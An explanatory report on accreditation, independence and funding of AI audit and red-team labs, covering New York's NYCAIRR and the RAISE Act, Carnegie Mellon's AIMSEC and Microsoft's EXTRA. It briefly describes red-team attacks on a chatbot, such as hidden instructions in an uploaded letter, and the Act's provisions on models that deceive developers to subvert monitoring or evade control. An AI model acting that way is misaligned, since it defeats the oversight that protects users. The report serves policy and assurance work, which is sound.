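# Accredited AI audit and red-team labs at universities and research networks

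## What independent AI labs do and how laboratories are accredited

Independent AI labs test AI systems that others have built and check the developers' claims about them. Universities and public research networks run some of these labs, and the rest are companies and non-profits. Their work is part of AI assurance, which means gathering and reporting evidence that lets other people judge whether an AI system or its developer meets stated requirements.

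Developers test their own systems too, and they know them better than any outsider does. They also want to sell them. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that under standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. (Her organisation does outside evaluations, so she had a stake in the argument.)

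An outside lab's report is useful only if the lab is competent and free to report what it finds, and readers can seldom judge either from the report. Labs usually demonstrate competence through accreditation, in which an authoritative body formally recognises that a lab can properly perform a defined list of tasks. Accreditation is much weaker evidence of independence, because an accredited lab may belong to the company whose products it tests. A university affiliation establishes neither competence nor independence, as a university lab may be unaccredited and depend on a single sponsor for its funding.

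### One chatbot, checked four ways

Suppose a company sells city governments a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about housing benefit, and one city is thinking of buying it.

An evaluation of the chatbot is a measurement. A lab writes 2,000 questions with known answers, puts them to the chatbot, and reports that it got 93% right in English and 81% in Spanish. The nearest term in standards is testing, which ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020), defines as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Somebody has to decide separately whether 81% is good enough for the city.

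In a red-team exercise, testers try to make the chatbot fail. They might pose as a landlord to get a tenant's file, coax the chatbot into advising a tenant to lie about income, or hide instructions in an uploaded letter. They then report the attacks that worked. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, describes red teaming as a job for outside researchers, though companies such as Microsoft also have their own red teams. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an empty list is only weak evidence that the chatbot is robust, because the testers may have had just two days. The city also can't use a list of twelve successful attacks to work out how often an ordinary tenant will get bad advice.

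An audit starts from criteria fixed beforehand. Suppose the city's draft contract requires 90% correct answers in every supported language, deletion of transcripts after 30 days, and a human to take over whenever a tenant mentions eviction. The auditor collects evidence on each point (the evaluation scores, the deletion logs, interviews with staff) and reaches a conclusion on each, such as that the chatbot fails the accuracy requirement in Spanish. Vague criteria make audits useless. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an advertising platform, where an auditor will get further by asking whether the platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act than by asking "Is there bias?"

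Certification is an outside body's statement that a product meets a named standard. For example, after the developer repairs the chatbot's Spanish answers, the body reviews the evidence and issues a certificate that version 3.2 meets the standard. If the developer issues the statement itself, ISO calls it a declaration. Neither document is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so a tenant who loses benefits through bad advice can't treat the certificate as a warranty.

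People in the field use these words loosely. At the Stanford workshop, Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI, described three kinds of third-party evaluation at the company: external red teaming it solicits, assessments by subject specialists, and independent research, some of which it funds. Ahmad also pointed out that there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, and in what areas.

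### Whose assessment it is

ISO classifies an assessment by who carries it out. If the developer's staff run the 2,000 questions, the assessment is first-party. If the city runs the same questions before buying, it is second-party, because the city has a user's interest in the chatbot. If a lab runs them that is independent of the developer and has no user's interest, it is third-party. An outside consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control is also making a first-party assessment.

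ISO lists regulators among second-party assessors because they represent users and the public, but Raji and colleagues give the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit. They also doubt that the label means much by itself. A third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the company under examination picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and the access, and if little has to happen afterwards. HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job candidates, came close to this when it commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation of only one assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue handled the publicity and required anyone who read the results to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

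Independence also differs from impartiality. ISO treats independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A lab that no developer controls can still be partial, for instance because it hopes for next year's contract. A company's in-house lab is never independent of the company, but it may still test impartially. ISO's definition of accreditation mentions competence, impartiality and consistent operation but not independence, so a manufacturer's own lab can be accredited. A note in the standard for testing laboratories (ISO, 2017) records that the committee took a list of near-synonyms for impartiality from another standard and deleted the word "independence" from it.

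### The chain of trust

Nobody on the city's staff can judge a lab's work on chatbots, so the city has to rely on the judgement of other people, who in turn rely on others.

The chain begins with a standard. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and it writes many of its testing standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The city needs two kinds of standard, one describing how a competent lab works and one describing what a good benefits chatbot does. National bodies vote on the text, so a published standard shows that they agreed on the requirements, not that any lab or chatbot meets them. ISO doesn't certify anyone, and its guidance page *Conformity assessment* directs companies to outside certification bodies. For AI, standards for labs are much more developed than standards for chatbots.

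Next, an accreditation body assesses the lab against the standard for labs. UKAS does this in Britain, ANAB in the United States and NATA in Australia. NATA's *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a peer review in which experienced professionals examine the lab. One tool is proficiency testing, in which several labs test the same item, here a frozen copy of one chatbot, and the organisers compare their results. The accreditation body's authority may come from government, but ISO also allows it to come from contracts or market acceptance. Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through international arrangements. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains that a single organisation of that name has managed these arrangements since January 1, 2026.

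The accreditation body vouches for a lab's competence, impartiality and consistency only on a listed set of tasks, called the scope of accreditation. A lab accredited to test electrical safety may also test chatbots well, but its accreditation does not cover that work. The accreditation body also does not check each report the lab issues afterwards.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) separates an evaluator's skill in applying a method from the method's ability to support the conclusion. A lab might run the 2,000 questions flawlessly every time, but they might all concern easy cases that tenants never get wrong. Chemistry labs can usually use methods with a long record, whereas for some questions about AI no reliable method exists yet. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when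 they meet such a question.

The lab then tests the chatbot and writes its report. The lab vouches for its results on one version under stated conditions. Kalkar and colleagues insist that such a finding applies to a defined service and use, and that nobody should extend it to a developer, a model family or a brand. If the developer swaps the underlying language model in March, the February report describes a product that tenants no longer use. Similarly, good results on housing benefit are not evidence of how well the chatbot handles immigration advice.

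The last party is the city, or a regulator, which relies on the report. Kalkar and colleagues call findings "evidence, not verdicts". The lab can report 81% in Spanish, but the city has to decide whether to buy, wait, or switch off the Spanish version. It also has to read the version number and the scope, because a buyer who looks only for the accreditation body's logo may be relying on an assessment of something else.

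### Four standards, one of which people often misread

Four standards come up again and again in AI assurance:

- ISO/IEC 17025 sets general requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of testing and calibration laboratories. It governs how the lab works and contains no pass mark for a chatbot.
- ISO/IEC 17020 does the same for inspection bodies, which examine an item and determine whether it meets requirements, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. ISO (2026) published the current edition in March 2026, and accredited inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.
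- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation governs its AI work.
- ISO/IEC 42006 is for the bodies that audit and certify those management systems. ISO (2025) wrote it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and IEC (2025) classes the certification as a third-party activity.

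ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard that misleads buyers. When a developer advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it means a certifier has examined how the company plans, operates, reviews and improves its handling of AI. The certifier does not have to test the company's chatbot. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper about AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, likewise describes the outcome as a finding about the organisation's management system, and says the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the European Union's AI Act, because the standard is not a technical specification for individual AI systems.

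The developer could therefore hold a valid certificate even if its chatbot gives wrong answers to a fifth of Spanish questions, as long as its procedures for finding and handling such faults meet the standard. The certificate is still useful, because a company that keeps version records and follows up complaints is easier to test and probably quicker to fix what a lab finds. Bodies such as UKAS can also assess and accredit the certifier, which makes the finding about management more reliable but adds no evidence about the chatbot's answers.

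### Why an outside audit needs institutions around it

By 2022, American legislators were proposing audits of algorithms, mostly ones that companies would carry out or commission themselves. To learn from auditing in older industries, Raji and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford compared 13 American schemes, including nursing-home inspections, organic labelling and the audit of company accounts. They looked at how each scheme picks its targets and sets the scope, how independent its auditors are, what access, protection and professional standards the auditors have, and what has to happen after the audit.

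Every scheme gave auditors some route to confidential information, which auditors of AI often lacked. Wherever the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor, some form of accreditation existed, which suggests that accreditation has served partly to reduce a conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues concluded that audits alone were unlikely to achieve accountability. They admitted that their evidence, drawn from many fields, was selective, and that the features may depend on one another, so that access, for example, may help only an auditor who is also independent. The evidence is good on payment and training but thinner on accreditation, where the paper offers more support for the claim that it is common than for the claim that it works.

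Their comparison yields five questions to ask about any AI lab: who pays it, who chooses it, what it may see, who checks its competence, and who controls publication. This report adds a sixth, which is who hosts the lab.

The host is the organisation that legally houses the lab and employs its staff. A university can bring expertise and sometimes scarce computing power, which NTIA found concentrated in the largest companies and some elite universities. It also brings academic incentives: Raji and colleagues warned that if lawmakers give access only to academics, they may pursue questions that lead to novel papers and neglect what affected communities need to know.

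A developer that pays for its audit often chooses the lab too, but the two roles can be separated, and either can make the audit less reliable. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them instead of the firm under audit. Other studies found that car owners who can choose their own inspectors pick lenient ones. A developer that pays into a fund can't pick a lenient lab if somebody else does the hiring.

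The questions a lab can answer depend on its access. A lab with only the public web page can put its own questions to the housing chatbot, but it needs the logs to see what tenants asked and where the chatbot failed them. Raji and colleagues called the lack of access the "most significant vulnerability of the current AI audit ecosystem" and didn't accept trade secrets as an excuse. The US standards institute NIST, for example, tests face-recognition software through a custom interface that protects the companies' models.

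Even experienced people need their competence checked. In one study, food-safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial showed that training and peer review improved their consistency. There is no obvious reason to expect chatbot testers to be more consistent. Strict requirements also limit who can do the work, and NTIA warned that demand for evaluators who are both qualified and rigorously independent could outstrip supply. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still found neither criteria nor institutions for certifying individual AI evaluators.

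ISO/IEC 17025 requires labs to keep what they learn confidential unless the customer agrees otherwise or the law compels disclosure, and NTIA noted that red teams may have to sign nondisclosure agreements before they start. A developer could then withhold a bad report on its chatbot and commission another. Raji and colleagues proposed a register of all audit reports, with summaries open to the public or to people whose requests are approved.

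## New York: a university network that tests frontier models for the state

On November 10, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR), which will test the most advanced AI models. The centre is at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). Hochul argued that too much is at risk for the state to rely on the companies' own assurances, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a FingerLakes1.com news report.

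The centre in Binghamton will connect more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their own institutions around the state. Its two interim co-directors also work elsewhere. Greg Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, and Jeannette Wing is Columbia University's executive vice president for research. Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes, provides the computing power.

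This arrangement divides the host's role among universities. Binghamton houses the centre, but a Columbia scientist who tests a model for it presumably remains Columbia's employee, under Columbia's contracts and conflict-of-interest rules.

### From a campus centre to a statewide tester

The plan has changed a good deal since Hochul announced the centre in January 2026. At the time, SUNY (2026) presented it as the first independent AI research centre at any American public university. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, written before the centre had premises, describes a research programme with four parts: safety and security, transparency, repeatable science, and the alignment of AI systems with ethical guidelines. The programme description mentions evaluating AI systems once, as one purpose of explaining how they reach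 decisions.

The university also gave five examples of its faculty's AI research. One professor is looking for digital footprints that reveal AI-generated content, and others study online hate speech, clickbait, and robots that assist visually impaired people. Only Zhaohan Xi's work on making large AI models more secure and reliable comes close to testing frontier models.

By November, evaluation had become the priority. The centre is now meant to assess the safety, security and operation of the most advanced models, and to develop tools, measurements and standards that researchers and policymakers can use to do the same. It will also train researchers, supply evidence for public policy and apply AI to medicine and infrastructure. New York plans to recruit nationally in fields that include the mathematical limits of AI, formal verification (proving that a system meets a specification), hardware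 security, biosecurity, and the behaviour of systems that act on their own.

Those specialisms suit a group that wants to understand frontier models, but they don't yet amount to a testing service. A research group picks a question, builds a method for it and publishes, whereas a testing lab has to run the same method on many models and get comparable results. Testing is duller, and the academic incentives that Raji and colleagues worried about favour research. NYCAIRR may well do both, but it would probably need permanent staff for the routine tests, because a professor with students and grants has little reason to repeat last year's evaluation on this year's model.

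The centre had not yet settled its priorities in November. Two days after the launch it began a three-day summit in Binghamton, and Targeted News Service carried the university's account under a headline about experts gathering "to sharpen focus for new research center".

### Who pays for what

The largest known contribution is a $30 million gift from a group of donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, though Binghamton University attributes the whole commitment to Secunda. The gift covers operating costs, meaning the centre's leadership, its faculty researchers and their research.

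A further $25 million is for the building and equipment. CNYBJ, a business newspaper in central New York, described it in January as research capital from SUNY, while Binghamton called it a "proposed" investment from the governor and the legislature. The launch report lists an initial $25 million from SUNY and separately lists state operating and capital support of an unstated amount. SUNY's $25 million and the state's capital support may overlap, so the safe total is $55 million plus an unknown amount from the state.

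The gift is modest for a network of this size. If it had to last five years, it would provide $6 million a year, or $75,000 for each of 80 scientists. That wouldn't cover a senior researcher's salary, let alone that of one whom an AI company is also trying to hire. The scientists' universities will presumably keep paying most of their salaries, leaving the gift to pay for some of their time and a small central staff.

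People can easily mistake Empire AI's much larger budget for the centre's. Hochul proposed the consortium in her third State of the State address, with $275 million of state money and $25 million each from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, according to StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*. It has since become a $500 million public-private initiative. SUNY lists itself, the City University of New York and the Flatiron Institute as the other founding members. The consortium's first machines are at the University at Buffalo. In January 2026 Hochul proposed expanding it to 11 times its former scale.

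Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, called the new centre part of the Empire AI project. In practice, NYCAIRR is one of the academic users that can run experiments on Empire AI's shared computers, and this access doesn't provide money to pay testers. Describing NYCAIRR as a $500 million lab would overstate its known budget about ninefold.

### What the RAISE Act makes developers hand over

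The centre's closest link to regulation is with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT administers the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and NYCAIRR will work with it at the state's request. Hochul signed the final version of the act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

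DIGIT could use the help. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported in Newsday that the office's first full-time employee would be its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. A lawyer can tell whether a developer has filed the right documents, but someone else has to judge whether the tests described in them are any good.

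The Act, as published on the New York State Senate website, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, whose combined revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Most of those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

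Suppose a large developer finishes training such a model in February 2027, uses it internally in March and releases it in April. The developer must already have published a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover its use of third parties to check this work, but the Act sets no minimum amount of outside testing and lets the developer choose the tester.

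During March, the developer must send DIGIT confidential summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the model deceives the developer to subvert its monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

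The developer must publish a transparency report by the day of release in April. The report must summarise the risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as protecting that information allows.

These disclosures let NYCAIRR's scientists compare a company's published framework with its transparency report and look for risks that neither document covers. But the Act doesn't require developers to let outsiders run their models at any stage, so a company can refuse to give NYCAIRR a model before release without violating it. For violations of the Act, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one.

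DIGIT may write further rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, and could probably use them to demand more documents. Its power to order a company to hand over a model for testing is doubtful, since the examples in the Act all concern information and plans.

### What the centre can test without special access

Two definitions in the Act make it easier for a willing developer to cooperate. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer could let NYCAIRR test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. And if a model deceives its developer's monitors during an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, that alone isn't a reportable incident, so the developer has less reason to fear that a thorough test will lead to a legal filing.

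Access still depends on the company's consent. Neither *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026), a story on the November launch, nor Binghamton's list of questions and answers mentions an agreement with any developer. An agreement could follow, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already let a few evaluators work inside their companies. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, which gives testers who want access to its next model a reason to be tactful about the current one.

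Without an agreement, the centre can test released models through the interfaces customers use. It can measure how often a model gives dangerous biological advice, or try to make an AI agent ignore its instructions. These tests would come too late to delay a launch, though their findings could still lead to repairs. The scientists also couldn't see what safeguards the developer has placed around the model, or compare the public version with one that lacks them.

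Researchers can study open-weight models much more thoroughly, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Empire AI's machines let researchers run such a model at scale, alter it and examine its internal workings. Even a larger supercomputer would not let them examine the internal workings of a model whose parameters stay on a company's own servers.

DIGIT might also share some of what it learns, because the Act allows it to send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", which the Act does not define. Binghamton is part of the state university, so the centre could perhaps qualify, but a scientist employed by Columbia, a private university, seems less likely to. DIGIT decides in each case. Even if it shared the developers' reports, they would describe tests that the developers chose and ran.

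The Act does not protect outsiders who test a model against its developer's wishes. It exempts universities from its duties when they do academic research on AI, and it also exempts the Empire AI consortium. These exemptions would spare New York's universities some paperwork if they trained a frontier model, but give them no right to examine other developers' models.

### No sign of accreditation

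The university exemption applies to "accredited colleges and universities". Here, "accredited" refers to ordinary academic accreditation, which covers an institution and its degrees, not the tests its scientists run.

Accreditation for testing is not among the aims reported at the launch or in Binghamton's description of the centre. The centre intends to help write standards for evaluating AI, but this would not replace accreditation.

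The network's structure would complicate an application for accreditation. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a lab to be a legal entity, or a defined part of one, that is legally responsible for its work. A loose group of 80 people with several employers does not meet this requirement. A small unit at Binghamton with its own staff, two or three fixed methods and control over who may sign a report would be a more plausible applicant. The other scientists could keep inventing methods, and the unit could adopt those that proved reliable.

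The centre opened in November, so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking accreditation. Without accreditation, though, outsiders have little besides the scientists' reputations to judge it by. Morrisett and Wing hold senior posts at major research universities, which is good evidence that they can judge research. Their posts don't show whether two teams in the network would get the same result from the same model, but the centre could check this cheaply through proficiency testing.

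### Independence from AI companies

NYCAIRR does best on independence from AI developers. Its known funding comes from donors and the state, and none of the funders named at the launch is an AI developer. The companies whose models are tested don't pay for the tests or choose who runs them.

Large developers pay the cost of administering the RAISE Act, in shares set by the Department of Financial Services, but the Act doesn't assign any of that money to the centre. If DIGIT used that money to commission tests from NYCAIRR, the arrangement would resemble the common pool that made environmental auditors more accurate.

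The centre has some looser ties to industry. Columbia University announced that Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, had given more than $1 million to support Empire AI's work on AI in higher education. The City University of New York leads that project, which is unrelated to testing Google's models. But in the same announcement, Wing listed attracting money from industry among Empire AI's successes. She was a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research from 2013 to 2017, according to Columbia University's biography, *Jeannette M. Wing*. That job ended nine years ago, so it is weak evidence of bias, and it probably helps her understand how these companies work.

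The 80 scientists' other work poses a greater risk. The centre plans to collaborate with industry, and the guest list for its invitation-only meeting included industry partners, according to Binghamton University's *Fall Summit*. A computer scientist in the network might hold a research grant from one developer, own shares in another and have former students at a third. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a lab to keep identifying risks to its impartiality, including those from its staff's relationships. NYCAIRR could adopt the same rule without waiting for accreditation, and publish the scientists' interests with each evaluation.

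### Independence from donors

Secunda leads the group whose gift pays for the centre's leadership and research, so the centre relies on his goodwill for much of its staff budget. CNYBJ reports that he is also the independent chair of the board of Empire AI, the consortium that provides the centre's computers. His philanthropy helped to pay for the November summit too.

None of this shows that Secunda has influenced a test, and Bloomberg isn't an obvious target for a lab that tests frontier models. The usual danger with a single large donor is that staff start planning their work around a renewal as the money runs out. The centre could reduce this danger by publishing the terms of the gift, including whether the donors have any say over appointments or topics. It could also name all the donors. Reports of the launch identify only Secunda, so their readers can't tell whether the others have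 investments in AI companies.

### Independence from the governor

The word "independent" fits the New York centre least well. In his story on the launch, Spangler wrote that New York would open "its own testing facility", which is a fair description. Hochul announced the centre in January and launched it in November. Binghamton, a state university, put it in a temporary building while lobbying for state money to build a permanent one. ISO classes regulators as second-party assessors, so a test that the centre runs for DIGIT might not even count as third-party.

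Hochul also has a political position to defend. Spangler reported in September that she has called President Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", and in July she imposed a year-long moratorium on building large data centres. Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House complains of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". In this dispute, a report that a leading model is dangerous would be more useful to the governor than a report that the companies' safeguards work well.

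She would find it hard to dictate a result to scientists at several universities, and both interim directors work for private ones. Pressure would more likely affect which models the centre tests first and when the results come out. Control over publication therefore matters, and the Act doesn't settle who has it. From January 2028 DIGIT must produce an annual report, which may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could include the centre's findings, after removing anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

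Findings from tests of public models are easier to protect, because the scientists need nothing from the state to obtain them and could publish them as ordinary research. Confidential material from DIGIT is harder to publish, because the Act exempts incident reports from New York's public-records law and requires DIGIT to restrict reports on internal use to authorised staff. If NYCAIRR relied on this material to learn about unreleased models, it would know more about them but could publish less.

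## Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft's red-team alliance: university work under a sponsor

A donors' gift and state money fund NYCAIRR. Sponsored research, in which an outside body pays for a piece of work and the university supplies the people, is more common in academic life. NIST, the US standards institute, is the sponsor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, while Microsoft, which develops and sells AI, is the sponsor in its External Red Team Alliance.

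### A centre that NIST pays for

In September 2024 NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million to set up the AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC) on its campus. NIST's researchers are supposed to work with the university's, along with partners from government and industry. Carnegie Mellon employs the centre's professors. NIST pays for research, which can include researchers' salaries, according to Carnegie Mellon's *AIMSEC / NIST Acknowledgements*.

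NIST does not sell a chatbot, so it gains nothing if a particular model does well. But it has its own priorities for AI, and the centre's three streams of work follow them, according to HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, a copy of the federal grant record. The researchers promised to classify the threats to large language models, find better measures of how well models withstand attack, and reduce the amount of confidential text that models memorise. They also promised a set of attacks for testing new models, which is the closest of these to what a testing lab would use every day.

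The grant averages $3 million a year. Its record, dated October 2024, lists an end date of October 1, 2026. AIMSEC was still active after that, with a policy memo on October 7 and a workshop two weeks later, so either NIST has extended the grant or the centre has found other money. The source of the funding matters for the centre's independence, because a new sponsor could well be a developer.

AIMSEC mostly produces research. It seems to develop methods and tools for testing models and leave most of the testing to others. Carnegie Mellon University lists 14 publications for 2026, the latest from June, and six for 2025. One is about measuring very rare failures on tests where models score almost perfectly, and another looks at what people ask chatbots about security and privacy. Judging by the titles, none is a routine test report on a newly released model. In September 2026 the centre also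 introduced MARS, an open-source environment where others can run their own tests.

AIMSEC's leaders seem to accept this division of labour. Carnegie Mellon University reports that in the October memo, the centre's research director, Ramayya Krishnan, and two colleagues proposed a national network of accredited testing sites with shared rules. The sites would evaluate software safely and help organisations that can't afford testing. AIMSEC calls itself a research hub, which doesn't need laboratory accreditation. But a buyer shouldn't treat NIST's funding of its research as a substitute for accreditation, because deciding to fund research is different from assessing whether the centre's staff can repeat a test and get the same answer.

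### A procedure for assessing somebody else's AI

The centre's most useful product for an auditor is probably the procedure in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026), which was presented at a conference in June. NIST, through AIMSEC, and a Carnegie Mellon centre sponsored by PwC both helped pay for it. PwC is an accountancy firm that already sells assurance for AI.

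Kim and colleagues avoid the word "audit", which they associate with punishment after the fact. They want assessors to visit a project several times, starting when it is only an idea, and to help improve it. Their procedure still has the main parts of an audit: criteria, evidence and a reported conclusion. They also use "third-party" more loosely than ISO does, to mean anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A colleague from another department would qualify.

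The assessor first identifies named people for six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. A responsibility assignment matrix then shows each role's level of responsibility at seven stages of an AI project, from deciding what problem to solve to monitoring the finished system. The assessor uses the matrix to decide whom to question about what. For example, a data scientist can explain the choice of model but may not know why the company wanted one.

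The assessor interviews these people using a protocol, a set of questions for each role and stage. The assessor should also collect the data, source code, models and any documentation.

The maturity matrix turns this material into grades. It divides each stage into subcategories and grades each one twice, once for process and once for outcome, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One subcategory covers whether the system fits the organisation's existing way of working. A team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how people do the task today, and the lowest outcome grade if the old way is simply better. Separate grades are sensible because a careful process doesn't guarantee a useful tool, and a careless team may still build one by luck.

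The last component is a template for the assurance report, with recommendations and one overall grade for the system. Kim and colleagues took the wording from financial auditing:

1. The assessor did not get enough access to evaluate the system.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but evidence that it follows best practice is missing.
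4. The system meets best practice and the state of the art.

The first grade is a good idea. An assessor who is refused the logs usually has to report that in a section on limitations, where readers may miss it, but here it is a prominent result. The weak point is the baseline, which Kim and colleagues drew from earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems. No standards body has agreed to it, so a company with a poor grade could reasonably question their authority to set it.

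### Two systems and seventeen people

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a private firm had already abandoned, and they interviewed four of the firm's employees. The second was a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing, and they interviewed seven people there. Each interview took one to two hours. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their views on the procedure.

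The interviews showed that the document tool existed largely because of the "aggressiveness of [the] business to show that they're doing something" with AI, as one of its leaders put it. There was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible, and nobody had properly consulted the employees who were meant to use it. Its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know the tool's later effects but had no way to find out.

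Staff turnover had also weakened the evidence. Three teams had worked on the housing tool, and one interviewee struggled to answer questions about work from long ago. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one assessment should probably have it early. That seems right for the document tool, since a few conversations with its intended users might have saved the whole cost of building it.

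The experts mostly found the procedure complete and easy to learn. One thought it was too general. Another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well, which limits its use for the frontier models that NYCAIRR wants to test. A lawyer at a car company couldn't "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and it is weaker than two case studies may suggest. They used the interviews about the document tool to design the maturity matrix and then applied it to the same tool, so only the housing tool was a fresh test. They also did the grading themselves. Nobody knows whether two outside assessors would give the same system the same grade, and the disagreements among food-safety inspectors are a reason to worry that they wouldn't.

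A bigger gap is that Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation. Half of the maturity matrix concerns outcomes, which they knew only from people's accounts. Under the procedure's own rules, an assessor with so little evidence should probably award the first grade, inadequate access. They also interviewed no one who needed housing. They recruited the experts through their own contacts, and the experts judged the procedure after a ten-minute presentation.

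The trial shows that long interviews can reveal why a project went wrong. It can't show that the procedure finds more than an experienced consultant taking notes would, or that organisations that follow its advice end up with better AI. Kim and colleagues describe a study that could settle this by assigning the procedure at random and following the systems for years, though it would cost far more than two sets of interviews.

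### What Microsoft's gifts buy

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, on July 27, 2026. The name suggests a team of outsiders attacking Microsoft's models, but that is the smaller part of what the company announced.

EXTRA has two parts, according to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. In the first, the company's AI Red Team gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents for research they were already doing on AI safety and security. Microsoft says it doesn't want to steer the research towards its products or fixed deliverables. In the second, Microsoft is building a network of specialists who will help with red teaming where its own staff lack the expertise, for instance in a particular language or type of attack.

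The gifts are small. Pistorius (2026) reported in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington received $25,000 for the lab of Tseng, who studies digital safety. NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its Alignment Research Group, which works on the longer-term risks of highly capable AI. That probably wouldn't pay for one doctoral student in the United States for a year. If all 18 labs received the same amount, the total would be $450,000, less than a tenth of NIST's award to Carnegie Mellon.

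Microsoft gives the EXTRA labs less money than it offers for other academic work, but more freedom. For example, it has invited universities to propose security projects for up to $150,000. Applicants had to pick from its list of research areas and plan for 12 to 18 months of work.

Microsoft gives these labs money, and the researchers choose what to study. They don't have to test Microsoft's products or anyone else's. Because the gifts carry no deliverables, the labs can presumably publish as they normally would. In its announcement, Microsoft doesn't promise them access to unreleased models, source code or logs. Nicolas Papernot, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in the announcement that partnerships let researchers "gain access to frontier technology", but Microsoft doesn't specify what that access includes.

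The specialist network is closer to real red teaming, but its terms are less clear. Microsoft identifies the gaps in its own expertise, so it will presumably choose the targets too. It has not stated what the specialists will see, whether it will pay them, or whether they may publish a successful attack. A professor considering an invitation should ask about publication first, because Microsoft could use an unpublished finding to make its product safer while customers learn nothing from it.

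Neither part is an independent audit of Microsoft, because the company selected the labs and decides which specialists to involve. Inviting outside criticism is still better than not inviting it, but Microsoft couldn't fairly cite EXTRA as evidence that 18 universities have checked its models.

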